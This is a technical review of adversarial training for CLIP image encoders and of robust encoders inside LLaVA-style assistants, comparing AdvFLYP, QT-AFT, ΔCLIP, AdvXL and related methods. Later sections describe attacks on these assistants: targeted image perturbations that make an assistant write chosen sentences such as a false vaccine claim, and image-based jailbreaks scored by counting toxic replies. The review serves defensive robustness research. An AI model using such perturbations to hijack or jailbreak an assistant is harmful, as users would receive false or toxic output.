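Xing and colleagues fine-tune the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on adversarially perturbed web images and keep the text encoder frozen. OpenAI's training data is private, so they use a random million pairs from LAION-400M, slightly fewer than the 1.2 million ImageNet photos that earlier methods use. As in ΔCLIP's training, PGD perturbs all 256 images in a batch together to raise the contrastive loss, but the attack is much weaker, with two steps and a radius of 1/255. Training stops when robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, a small labelled dataset, has not improved for ten epochs. A run therefore uses at least ten million samples, compared with 5.76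 billion for ΔCLIP.

Web captions often fit their images badly, and attacks on such pairs can distort the encoder's vectors. A fuller version of AdvFLYP adds two penalties to limit this. Let U hold the new encoder's vectors for the attacked images in a batch, scaled to length 1. U₀ holds the original CLIP's vectors for the same attacked images, and V holds the new encoder's vectors for the clean ones. The penalty on features is

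$$L_{\mathrm{feat}}=\frac{1}{N}\big(\|U-U_0\|_F+\|U-V\|_F\big),$$

where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the summed squared differences. The U₀ term limits drift from the original CLIP, and the V term keeps attacked images close to their clean versions.

The penalty on logits compares the probabilities with which the model matches images to captions. If P, P₀ and Q are the probabilities that result from U, U₀ and V, it is

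$$L_{\mathrm{logit}}=\frac{1}{N}\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. PMG-AFT had already added this penalty to TeCoA.

Unlike FARE, AdvFLYP ties the new encoder to the original CLIP's vectors for attacked images. Those vectors may be wrong because the original isn't robust, which may be why the comparison with clean images matters. In a test on 100,000 pairs, removing that comparison from both penalties hurt clean accuracy in particular.

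### Results on 14 datasets

The table gives average zero-shot accuracy in percent. The last three columns are results under AutoAttack at increasing radii.

| Model, all ViT-B/32 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 62.0 | <0.1 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.0 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 32.2 | 16.6 | 2.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 33.9 | 17.0 | 2.3 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 34.9 | 19.0 | 4.2 |
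| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 | 20.4 | 4.0 |

(The table omits TGA-ZSR, which fails almost completely under AutoAttack.)

TeCoA lowers the original CLIP's clean accuracy by 10.7 points. AdvFLYP lowers it by 7.8 points, or 6.2 with its feature and logit penalties, so training on web pairs avoids about a quarter of TeCoA's drop even without the penalties. The feature penalty helps clean accuracy most, adding 3.2 points when used alone, while the logit penalty alone adds 2.5 points of robustness.

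FARE's low robustness here is probably due more to its settings than to its method. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues found FARE and TeCoA about equally robust outside ImageNet, but here FARE is 11 points behind TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten attack steps because they thought short fine-tuning might need a stronger attack. Xing and colleagues report using two steps, and their learning rate of 10⁻⁴ is ten times the rate Schlarmann and colleagues chose.

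Under attacks of size 4/255, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy falls to about 4%. ΔCLIP averaged 54.6% on a different set of datasets, but it was trained against attacks of that size and AdvFLYP was not. AdvFLYP's result therefore doesn't rule out achieving robustness at 4/255 by fine-tuning on web pairs.

On individual datasets, web data affects AdvFLYP much as it does ΔCLIP. On Stanford Cars, AdvFLYP has 22.5% robust accuracy at 1/255, compared with 11.8% for TeCoA, and 45.0% clean accuracy, compared with 34.1%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, its robust accuracy is 4.7%, compared with TeCoA's 13.1%. ΔCLIP also had its largest lead on Stanford Cars and did worse than the fine-tuned models on EuroSAT. Since AdvFLYP started from a pretrained CLIP, this pattern probably comes from the web data and not from random starting weights.

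### Where ImageNet training still wins

Fine-tuning on ImageNet is still better for ImageNet itself. The next table compares PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet's labels, with AdvFLYP using both penalties, under a PGD-10 attack at 1/255.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, attacked | AdvFLYP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8 | 61.7 | 52.4 | 39.4 | 31.2 |
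| ImageNet-R | 65.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| ObjectNet | 33.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

PMG-AFT leads by 8 to 9 points on ImageNet, but AdvFLYP is slightly ahead on all four of its variants. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that PMG-AFT has partly memorised ImageNet's images.

The ImageNet-A results are evidence against overfitting to ImageNet as the main explanation for lost accuracy. AdvFLYP trained on varied web images but still loses more than half of CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet-A, almost as much as PMG-AFT. ΔCLIP, which trained on a thousand times as many web pairs, also had its largest deficit on this dataset.

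Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 clean images for ten epochs, which gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet's narrowness lowers accuracy without attacks. Average accuracy on the 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5% with ImageNet photos but rose to 62.1% with web pairs. This gap of about 1.6 points is much smaller than the 7.8 points that AdvFLYP loses when it trains on attacked web images. The clean and adversarial runs differ in length and learning rate, but most of AdvFLYP's drop in accuracy seems to come from the attacks.

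More web data improves both clean accuracy and robustness. With 100,000 pairs, AdvFLYP with both penalties reaches 53.7% clean accuracy and 31.8% under AutoAttack at 1/255. With a million pairs, these figures rise to 55.8% and 37.7%. The larger dataset also means more training samples per epoch, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Increasing the batch size from 256 to 512 or 1,024 pairs improves clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that PGD is less effective at finding strong attacks when it alters so many images together.

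Training the text encoder along with the image encoder lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 points and clean accuracy by 2.0, which supports the decision to freeze the text encoder in AdvXL and ΔCLIP.

### Images, captions or loss

AdvFLYP changes TeCoA's images, text and loss all at once. The appendix of *Finetune Like You Pretrain* has enough results to roughly separate their effects. The table reports robust accuracy averaged over the same 14 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255.

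| Images | Text | Loss | Penalties | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names | classification | logit | 33.9 |
| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | logit | 33.3 |
| ImageNet | generated captions | contrastive | both | 36.9 |
| LAION-400M | web captions | contrastive | both | 37.7 |

Changing only the loss doesn't help. One likely reason is that a batch of 256 ImageNet photos contains about 33 pairs of photos from the same category. Both photos in a pair have the same text, but the contrastive loss treats each photo's text as a wrong match for the other.

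The largest gain, 3.6 points, comes with captions that the AI model Qwen2.5-VL generated for the ImageNet photos. That step also adds the feature penalty, which made little difference to robustness in other tests. Switching to web images and captions adds only another 0.8 points on average. Robust accuracy rises from 19.3% to 24.6% on Stanford Cars and from 29.0% to 34.4% on the scene dataset SUN397, but falls from 65.0% to 59.9% on Pets. Web images probably help most with subjects that are rare in ImageNet, which has many dog breeds but few kinds of car.

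The average may understate the value of web images, because their captions are noisy while the ImageNet photos have detailed generated ones. Web images with detailed captions might do better than either. ΔCLIP uses both kinds of caption for its web images, but no experiment compares the options under attack.

### QT-AFT: better captions for ImageNet

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen had already tested captions in 2025. Their method, QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), keeps ImageNet's photos but replaces the class names with descriptions of about 50 words. InternVL-2.5-8B, another vision-language model, wrote the descriptions. For attacked images $z_i$, clean images $x_i$ and captions $t_i$, the loss in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* combines FARE with the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss:

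$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\|\phi(z_i)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\|_2^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\psi(t_j))/\tau}}\right].$$

The weight λ is 10.

Using captions instead of class names changes what the attack damages. On average, a clean ImageNet photo has a cosine similarity of 0.285 with its class name and 0.313 with its caption. TeCoA's attack, which uses class names, lowers these to 0.120 and 0.203, so much of what the caption describes survives. QT-AFT's attack, which uses captions, lowers them to 0.171 and 0.091. An encoder trained against QT-AFT's attack therefore has to learn to preserve colours, surroundings and other details as well as the object's category.

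The table shows results for ViT-B/16 models trained at 4/255. The attacks are the two versions of APGD from the *Robust CLIP* protocol, also at 4/255.

| Model | 16 datasets, clean | 16 datasets, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3 | 21.8 | 63.3 | 32.8 |
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 20.0 |
| FARE's loss plus class names | 49.7 | 23.3 | 58.0 | 26.9 |
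| QT-AFT | 51.6 | 25.8 | 51.9 | 19.6 |

Fine-tuning with captions instead of class names lowers clean accuracy and robustness on ImageNet, but raises them by 1.9 and 2.5 points on other datasets. Training on class names helps on ImageNet because the test uses the same names, while captions give the encoder more information that transfers to other datasets.

The wording of the captions has smaller effects. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowers robustness by 1.5 points and shuffling the words lowers it by 1.8 points, but keeping only the nouns lowers it by just 0.2 points. Keeping only the nouns also removes adjectives and adverbs, so it should hurt at least as much as removing those alone. Differences of this size may therefore be partly chance.

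QT-AFT's advantage also depends on the encoder's size. With ViT-L/14, it beats FARE by 2.6 points on clean images across 12 datasets but trails it by 0.9 points under attack. PCAM, a medical dataset with two categories, causes that deficit. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM both with and without an attack, which suggests it assigns nearly every image to the same category. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT is 0.8 points more robust than FARE, a smaller lead than it had with ViT-B/16.

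QT-AFT is easy to adopt in an existing system because Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen offer both encoders, on the *QT-AFT* weights page, for use with OpenAI's original text encoder. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* also uses richer descriptions to create the training attacks and reports better robustness across 16 datasets.

AdvFLYP and QT-AFT both find that better text improves robustness outside ImageNet by a few points. ΔCLIP's average lead over FARE-4 was about 31 points, so the choice of text explains little of that lead unless its effect grows greatly with longer training. Web images seem to matter mainly for particular subjects. The remaining possible explanations are the model's size, the training radius, the amount of adversarial training and the starting weights.

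### Does a random start help?

In theory, adversarial training from scratch might work better than adversarial fine-tuning, but *Feature Purification* (2020) finds that in practice starting from ordinary trained weights works no worse and sometimes better. The theoretical reason is that, according to the paper, ordinary training gives a network features that mix in faint traces of many patterns, and small attacks can exploit these mixtures. Adversarial fine-tuning has to remove them, while adversarial training from random weights should avoid learning them.

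The closest controlled test is by Singh and colleagues, who trained ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP-style models. They adversarially trained six networks for 50 epochs at 4/255, once from random weights and once from weights already trained on ImageNet without attacks. Starting from the pretrained weights raised clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points across the six networks. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, clean accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.8% and robust accuracy from 31.8% to 39.1%.

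The networks that started from ordinary pretrained weights had extra clean training, so the total compute wasn't equal. Fifty epochs of ImageNet are also only about 64 million samples. A randomly initialized network may need longer to catch up, and there is no equivalent comparison at 300 epochs. Still, the results give no evidence that ordinary pretraining leaves weaknesses that adversarial training can't remove.

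Starting from random weights is not enough to produce ΔCLIP's kind of robustness either. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared AdvXL's encoders with smaller ones trained adversarially from scratch on ImageNet alone. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and tested zero-shot classification under attack. AdvXL's encoders did well, while the ImageNet-only encoders transferred poorly. They attribute the difference to AdvXL's adversarial pretraining on web images and text, but its encoders are also larger and were trained for much longer.

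*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) argues that a network needs robust pretraining to be robust on new classification tasks. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a robustly pretrained ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 took the top two places in a ranking of models after five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Among the largest networks, however, a ViT-B with ordinary pretraining and a CLIP-trained ConvNeXt-B ranked just above a robustly pretrained ConvNeXt-B. Both studies compare robust and ordinary weights as starting points for a short fine-tuning run. Their results are consistent with the idea that robustness takes a lot of adversarial training, but they don't test whether that training has to start from random weights.

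### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an image encoder, such as a ViT-L/14, on DataComp-1B twice, once from random weights and once from an ordinary CLIP encoder trained on the same data. Both runs would use the same frozen text encoder, captions, losses, image sizes, attacks and number of attacked samples. Each would need its own learning rate, since a rate that suits random weights could destroy what the pretrained encoder has learned.

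The run from ordinary weights would still have used more compute in total. A third run could correct for this by starting from random weights and training on extra attacked images. PGD-2 takes three passes per image, so ordinary training on 5.12 billion samples takes about as much compute as adversarial training on 1.7 billion.

Testing the encoders after 10 million, 100 million and a billion attacked samples would show whether any advantage lasts. If starting from random weights helps, the encoder that did so should eventually overtake the other. If the amount of adversarial training matters most, the encoder that started from ordinary pretrained weights should lead early and do at least as well by the end. ImageNet results make the second outcome more likely, but there seems to be no such published test for a CLIP-style model.

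## Robust encoders inside vision-language assistants

An attack on a zero-shot classifier can change only the category it picks. LLaVA and similar assistants write free text about an image, so an attacker can try to make them produce any sentence, such as a false claim or a link to a malicious website. Two groups have built versions of LLaVA around adversarially pretrained encoders. Wang and colleagues used ΔCLIP, and a team led by Hashmat Malik used AdvXL's encoders. Both groups' assistants withstand attacks much better than LLaVA with FARE-4. How much performance they lose on clean images seems to depend on whether the last stage of the encoder's training used ImageNet's labels.

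### From pixels to text

LLaVA joins an image encoder to a language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for 336-pixel images and Vicuna-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The encoder produces a vector for each of the image's 576 patches. A small network, the projector, turns these into the kind of vectors Vicuna uses for words. Vicuna then processes the image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer a word at a time.

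Training has two stages. Developers first train only the projector, on images with captions. They then train the projector and the language model together on example questions and answers about images, which is called instruction tuning. The encoder normally stays frozen throughout. For an image x, a question q and a correct answer with words $y_1,\dots,y_T$, both stages minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{inst}}(x,q,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},q,\phi(x)\big),$$

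where φ is the image encoder and θ stands for the assistant's weights.

Suppose the question is "What animal is this?" and the assistant gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. An untargeted attack alters the image to raise the loss for the correct answer. Lowering the probability of "dog" to 0.05, for example, raises the loss to 3.0. A targeted attack alters the image to lower the loss for a sentence the attacker chooses. In both cases, the language model receives information about the image only through φ(x), so an attack can mislead it by making the dog photo's vectors resemble those of a pizza.

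In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that worked by fooling one particular encoder. They altered COCO photos by up to 4/255 to make LLaVA with OpenAI's encoder write bad captions, and its CIDEr score fell from 126.5 to 3.0. (CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions of the same photo, and it can exceed 100.) The same altered photos hardly affected assistants with a similar language model but a different encoder. The assistant with FARE-4 scored 117.4 and the one with AdvXL's ViT-g/14 scored 110.3, both about the same as on clean photos.

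### Replacing OpenAI's encoder with ΔCLIP

ΔLLaVA uses ΔCLIP as LLaVA's image encoder and is trained on clean images as usual. Wang and colleagues tested it on COCO captioning, VQAv2's general questions about photos, and TextVQA's questions about text in photos. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy in percent for the other two.

| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
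|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 26.2 | 10.2 |
| ΔCLIP (ΔLLaVA) | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 42.7 | 29.8 |

On COCO, ΔLLaVA keeps about 83% of its clean score under attack, compared with 49% for FARE-4. ΔLLaVA's captions of attacked photos score nearly as high as FARE-4's captions of clean ones. When the attack radius is doubled to 8/255, ΔLLaVA scores 76.4 and FARE-4 scores 30.4. Wang and colleagues attacked 500 random samples per dataset, which is too few to measure differences of a point or two but easily enough to detect gaps this large.

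ΔLLaVA also seems to beat ordinary LLaVA on clean questions, especially those about text. However, the OpenAI encoder in this table appears to be the 224-pixel version, while ΔCLIP takes 336-pixel images, on which small print is easier to read. The lead disappears when Wang and colleagues use OpenAI's 336-pixel encoder in a separate set of tests on clean images:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ordinary LLaVA | ΔLLaVA | FARE-4 | TeCoA-4 |
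|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | general questions | 76.6 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 62.9 |
| GQA | reasoning about a scene | 62.0 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| VizWiz | questions from visually impaired people | 54.1 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 55.7 |
| ScienceQA | science questions with images | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 65.3 |
| TextVQA | reading text | 46.1 | 45.1 | 27.1 | 20.4 |
| MME-Perception | recognition at several levels of detail | 1511 | 1442 | 1293 | 1187 |
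| POPE | hallucinated objects | 85.9 | 84.8 | 77.8 | 75.0 |

ΔLLaVA trails ordinary LLaVA on all seven benchmarks, but by less than 2 points on the six that use a 100-point scale and by about 5% on MME-Perception. These losses are small for an encoder that scores 31 points below OpenAI's on ImageNet-A. Perhaps the questions rarely depend on photos that difficult, or the language model compensates for some of what the encoder misses. The paper does not include a LLaVA built on a non-robust encoder that matches ΔCLIP more closely, such as CLIPA-v2's ViT-H/14.

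POPE measures hallucination with yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in the picture. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the objects present that it finds. "Yes" is the correct answer to half the questions, so a model that always said "yes" would score 67. TeCoA-4's 75.0 and FARE-4's 77.8 are only about 8 and 11 points above that.

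In one example, a girl rides a scooter in what may be a park, and the assistants with TeCoA and FARE wrongly report a bench. The setting seems to prompt the error. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoders' 224-pixel images cause some of these errors, but resolution probably isn't the main cause, because FARE-4 still scored only 77.1 on POPE when Malik's team later retrained it at 336 pixels.

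### Adversarial instruction tuning

ΔLLaVA's language model sees only clean images during training. Δ²LLaVA adds a second defence by attacking the images during instruction tuning as well:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_{\mathrm{inst}}(x+\delta,q,y).$$

Wang and colleagues trained Δ²LLaVA-4 with PGD-3 at 4/255 and Δ²LLaVA-8 with PGD-5 at 8/255. To save compute, they used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. They also trained the image encoder, at a twentieth of the base learning rate.

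| Assistant | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

At 8/255, Δ²LLaVA-8 gains 11.3 points over ΔLLaVA on VQAv2, 4.9 on COCO and 4.8 on TextVQA, but only 0.4 on Flickr30k. On clean images it loses 5.3, 11.5, 4.5 and 14.0 points on the same four datasets, respectively. Its COCO captions are worse than ΔLLaVA's even under attack at 4/255. Δ²LLaVA-4 looks like the better choice for most uses. At 4/255 it gains 4.3 points on COCO and 5.3 on VQAv2, and it loses only 3.5 and 1.0 on clean images.

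The two Δ²LLaVA models started from the same encoder and differ only in the attack used for tuning. The one tuned with the stronger attack has a clean COCO score 8.0 lower and clean VQAv2 accuracy 4.3 points lower. This suggests a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as did AdvXL's fine-tuning experiments.

Adversarial instruction tuning doesn't work without a robust encoder. Wang and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP and got "a completely crashed model", but they give no scores. In June 2026, Malik and colleagues measured the same failure in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They attacked the images during instruction tuning but kept the encoder frozen. On clean images, the average caption score for COCO and Flickr30k fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on four question sets fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under their strongest attack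 at 8/255, both averages were zero.

A likely reason is that PGD can make a non-robust encoder produce almost any vectors. The image then carries little reliable information about the correct answer, so the language model learns during training to rely on it less. That would explain why the assistant also gets worse on clean images.

The same tuning improved robustness with an adversarially pretrained ViT-L/14. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and average question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the average caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and average accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%. Also attacking images during the projector's training stage brought almost no further benefit.

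Freezing the encoder mattered more. When Malik and colleagues trained it along with the rest of the model, the caption score under attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder in Δ²LLaVA, though slowly, and report no version with a frozen one. Δ²LLaVA might therefore do better if its encoder were frozen.

### Making an assistant write a chosen sentence

Wang and colleagues tested targeted attacks with six target strings, including a false claim about vaccines, advice to sell stocks and an insult. They tried each string on ten COCO photos, so every assistant faced 60 attacks at each radius. At 4/255, all 60 succeeded against ordinary LLaVA and none succeeded against the assistants with robust encoders. At 16/255, where the changes to the photos are often visible, results for the robust assistants vary widely. The table also gives the CIDEr scores of the robust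 assistants' captions under attack.

| Assistant | Attack success, 16/255 | CIDEr, 4/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA-4 | 26.7% | 65.2 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 65.0% | 80.4 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 55.0% | 121.1 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 20.0% | 113.3 | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 3.3% | 107.8 | 37.0 |

(The 3.3% means 2 successes in 60. A second table in the same paper lists a third success, which would make it 5%.)

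Targeted attacks succeed against ΔLLaVA about twice as often as against the assistant with TeCoA-4, even though ΔLLaVA is much more robust in every untargeted test. Wang and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA-4 assistant tends to write captions that depend little on the image. An assistant that described every photo as "a man standing in a room" would be useless, but its attack success rate would be zero because it would never produce the attacker's sentence.

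The caption scores partly support this. At 4/255, where no targeted attack succeeded against either model, TeCoA-4's captions score about half as high as ΔLLaVA's. At 16/255, a hijacked caption scores close to zero. If all hijacked captions scored that low, the captions that weren't hijacked would average about 41 for ΔLLaVA and 30 for TeCoA-4, so TeCoA-4's captions are also less accurate when the attack fails.

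But ignoring the image can't fully explain TeCoA-4's resistance, and some of it may be real. FARE-4's captions at 4/255 are also much worse than ΔLLaVA's, yet attackers still succeeded against FARE-4 65% of the time. With only ten photos per string, the gap between FARE-4 and ΔLLaVA could be chance, though the one between ΔLLaVA and TeCoA-4 probably isn't.

Δ²LLaVA-8 avoids this ambiguity, since it has both the lowest success rate and much better captions than TeCoA-4. Adversarial instruction tuning therefore helps far more against these large targeted attacks than on ordinary captioning. Some of the 16/255 images designed to fool the Δ²LLaVA models also contain fragments of the target sentence that a person can see, even though PGD was not designed to draw letters. Apparently the easiest remaining way to make the model write certain words was to put those words in the picture.

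Malik and colleagues ran a similar test in *Robust-LLaVA*, with three target strings and 25 photos for each. No attack succeeded against LLaVA with AdvXL's ViT-g/14 at radii of up to 8/255. Its CIDEr score at 8/255 was 109.6, so its captions still described the photos. Against LLaVA with FARE-4, attacks at that radius succeeded 12% of the time on average, and the CIDEr score was 53.9.

### Mapping robust features to CLIP's

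AdvXL's finished encoders are harder to put in an assistant than ΔCLIP because their last training stages used ImageNet's labels, which might have erased much of what they had learned from web captions. Malik and colleagues checked for this before a full LLaVA training run, using the previously mentioned linear maps to CLIP's vectors.

Their test freezes the robust encoder $\phi_r$ and OpenAI's encoder $\phi_c$, and trains only a matrix W between them. In the 2025 version, W minimises

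$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big\|\phi_c(x_i)-W\phi_r(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

over batches of B ImageNet photos. The vector $W\phi_r(x)$ can then stand in for CLIP's own image vector, and CLIP's text vectors turn the pair into a zero-shot classifier.

A linear map W can recombine the information in a vector but can't add any. If a robust encoder gives a daisy and a sunflower the same vector, W also maps them to identical outputs, and no choice of text can separate them. Good zero-shot accuracy after the mapping therefore means that the encoder kept the relevant distinctions.

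Some robustness carries over too, because

$$\big\|W\phi_r(x+\delta)-W\phi_r(x)\big\|_2\le\|W\|\,\big\|\phi_r(x+\delta)-\phi_r(x)\big\|_2,$$

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch any distance. If an attack moves the robust vector by 0.2 and W stretches distances at most threefold, the mapped vector moves by at most 0.6. A W that stretches distances a lot could still undo the encoder's robustness, so Malik and colleagues attacked the combined system directly.

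Under PGD-10 at 1/255, the two mapped AdvXL encoders reached 40% to 85% accuracy on six datasets, including CIFAR-100, Pets and the human-action dataset UCF101. A ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101 adversarially trained on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on all six, and a larger ImageNet-only network, ConvNeXt-L, also did worse than AdvXL. AdvXL was trained at four times this radius, so the evaluation tests which distinctions survive the mapping more than it tests resistance to strong attacks.

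The difference makes sense, because AdvXL had learned to match images to web captions, which takes many details that aren't needed to sort images into ImageNet's categories. Training with a frozen text encoder also arranged its image vectors by meaning, probably in much the same way as CLIP's, which makes a linear translation between them easier. The short ImageNet stages evidently didn't erase all of this.

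### How much the ImageNet stage costs

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA its usual two-stage training with AdvXL's ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14. Under attack at 4/255, the ViT-g/14 assistant scored 76.6 on COCO and 49.3% on VQAv2, against 35.1 and 28.9% for FARE-4. On clean images it was worse than FARE-4 at captioning, with 110.4 against 117.3 on COCO, and much worse at reading text, with 24.3% against 33.4% on TextVQA. (The attack is stronger than in some of the other experiments here, so scores are comparable only within a paper.)

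Their 2026 study added two encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, which it describes as AdvXL models without the ImageNet stage. The attacked columns in the next table show results under a two-stage attack at 8/255, in which the second stage retries the images on which the first stage failed. OKVQA has questions that require outside knowledge.

| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | OKVQA, clean | OKVQA, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
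|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 121.3 | 1.6 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | 108.7 | 17.9 | 52.4 | 8.1 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 | 77.3 | 11.3 | 45.0 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 106.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 8.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 108.4 | 45.3 | 52.0 | 25.1 | 22.6 | 9.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ViT-L/14 | 120.3 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 26.6 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
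| AdvXLCLIP-H, ViT-H/14 | 122.7 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 | 17.8 |

The ViT-H/14 model with the ImageNet stage scores 16 points lower on clean COCO photos than the one without it, and has half the accuracy on clean TextVQA. It is also less robust on all three datasets. Training on ImageNet's labels rewards an encoder for recognising objects but not for reading signs. This comparison is some of the clearest evidence that adversarial training on ImageNet makes an encoder worse at other tasks, even when the encoder has already trained on billions of attacked web images.

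AdvXLCLIP-H may not be exactly the model that AdvXL fine-tuned on ImageNet, though. AdvXL pretrained its ViT-H/14 on 84-pixel images, which would make it a poor starting point for reading text. Its published large model was also a ViT-L/16, not a ViT-L/14. ΔCLIP comes in both AdvXLCLIP sizes, and AdvXLCLIP-H scores close to ΔLLaVA, so the AdvXLCLIP models could be ΔCLIP models under another name. If so, they had extra training on larger web images, and the ImageNet stage would account for less of the difference.

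AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as FARE-4 but scores about three times as high on attacked COCO photos and attacked questions in OKVQA and TextVQA, so model size can't explain the gap. One remaining difference is that developers can put FARE into a finished LLaVA, while AdvXL-type encoders require LLaVA's training to start again. Retraining gives the language model a chance to adapt to the robust vectors. The AdvXL-type encoder also beat FARE-4 in OpenFlamingo, an assistant with a different language model.

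### Combining encoders, and bad weather

Since robust encoders lose some clean performance, a developer might pair one with OpenAI's CLIP encoder and feed both sets of vectors to the language model. Malik and colleagues tried this and found that the assistant was about as vulnerable as its weakest encoder. Adding OpenAI's CLIP to AdvXL's ViT-g/14 raised the clean COCO score from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the score under a simpler attack at 4/255 from 93.2 to 18.1. Adding FARE-4 instead resulted in a score of 64.8 under the same attack. The language model had learned to use whichever vectors were most informative on clean images, and the attacker could still corrupt those.

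They also tested non-adversarial image corruptions, such as fog, snow and blur, at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the worst fog, the COCO score fell by 14% with OpenAI's encoder, 57% with AdvXL's ViT-g/14 and 84% with FARE-4. When they reduced the image's contrast, the score fell by 31% with OpenAI's encoder and by about 95% with the other two. AdvXL was more robust than OpenAI's encoder to random noise and JPEG compression.

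One might expect this pattern from adversarial training. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring colour values, so an encoder that has learned to ignore changes of 4/255 may also ignore much of the picture. Noise and JPEG compression leave the large differences intact.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets an assistant to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. In Malik and colleagues' first test, the attacker alters an image to encourage harmful replies and pairs it with about 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. An automatic classifier then counts the toxic replies.

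| Image encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE-4 | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 139 | 137 | 231 |

(The paper's main text gives the middle column's counts for 128/255, but its appendix, which covers all three radii, lists them under 64/255.)

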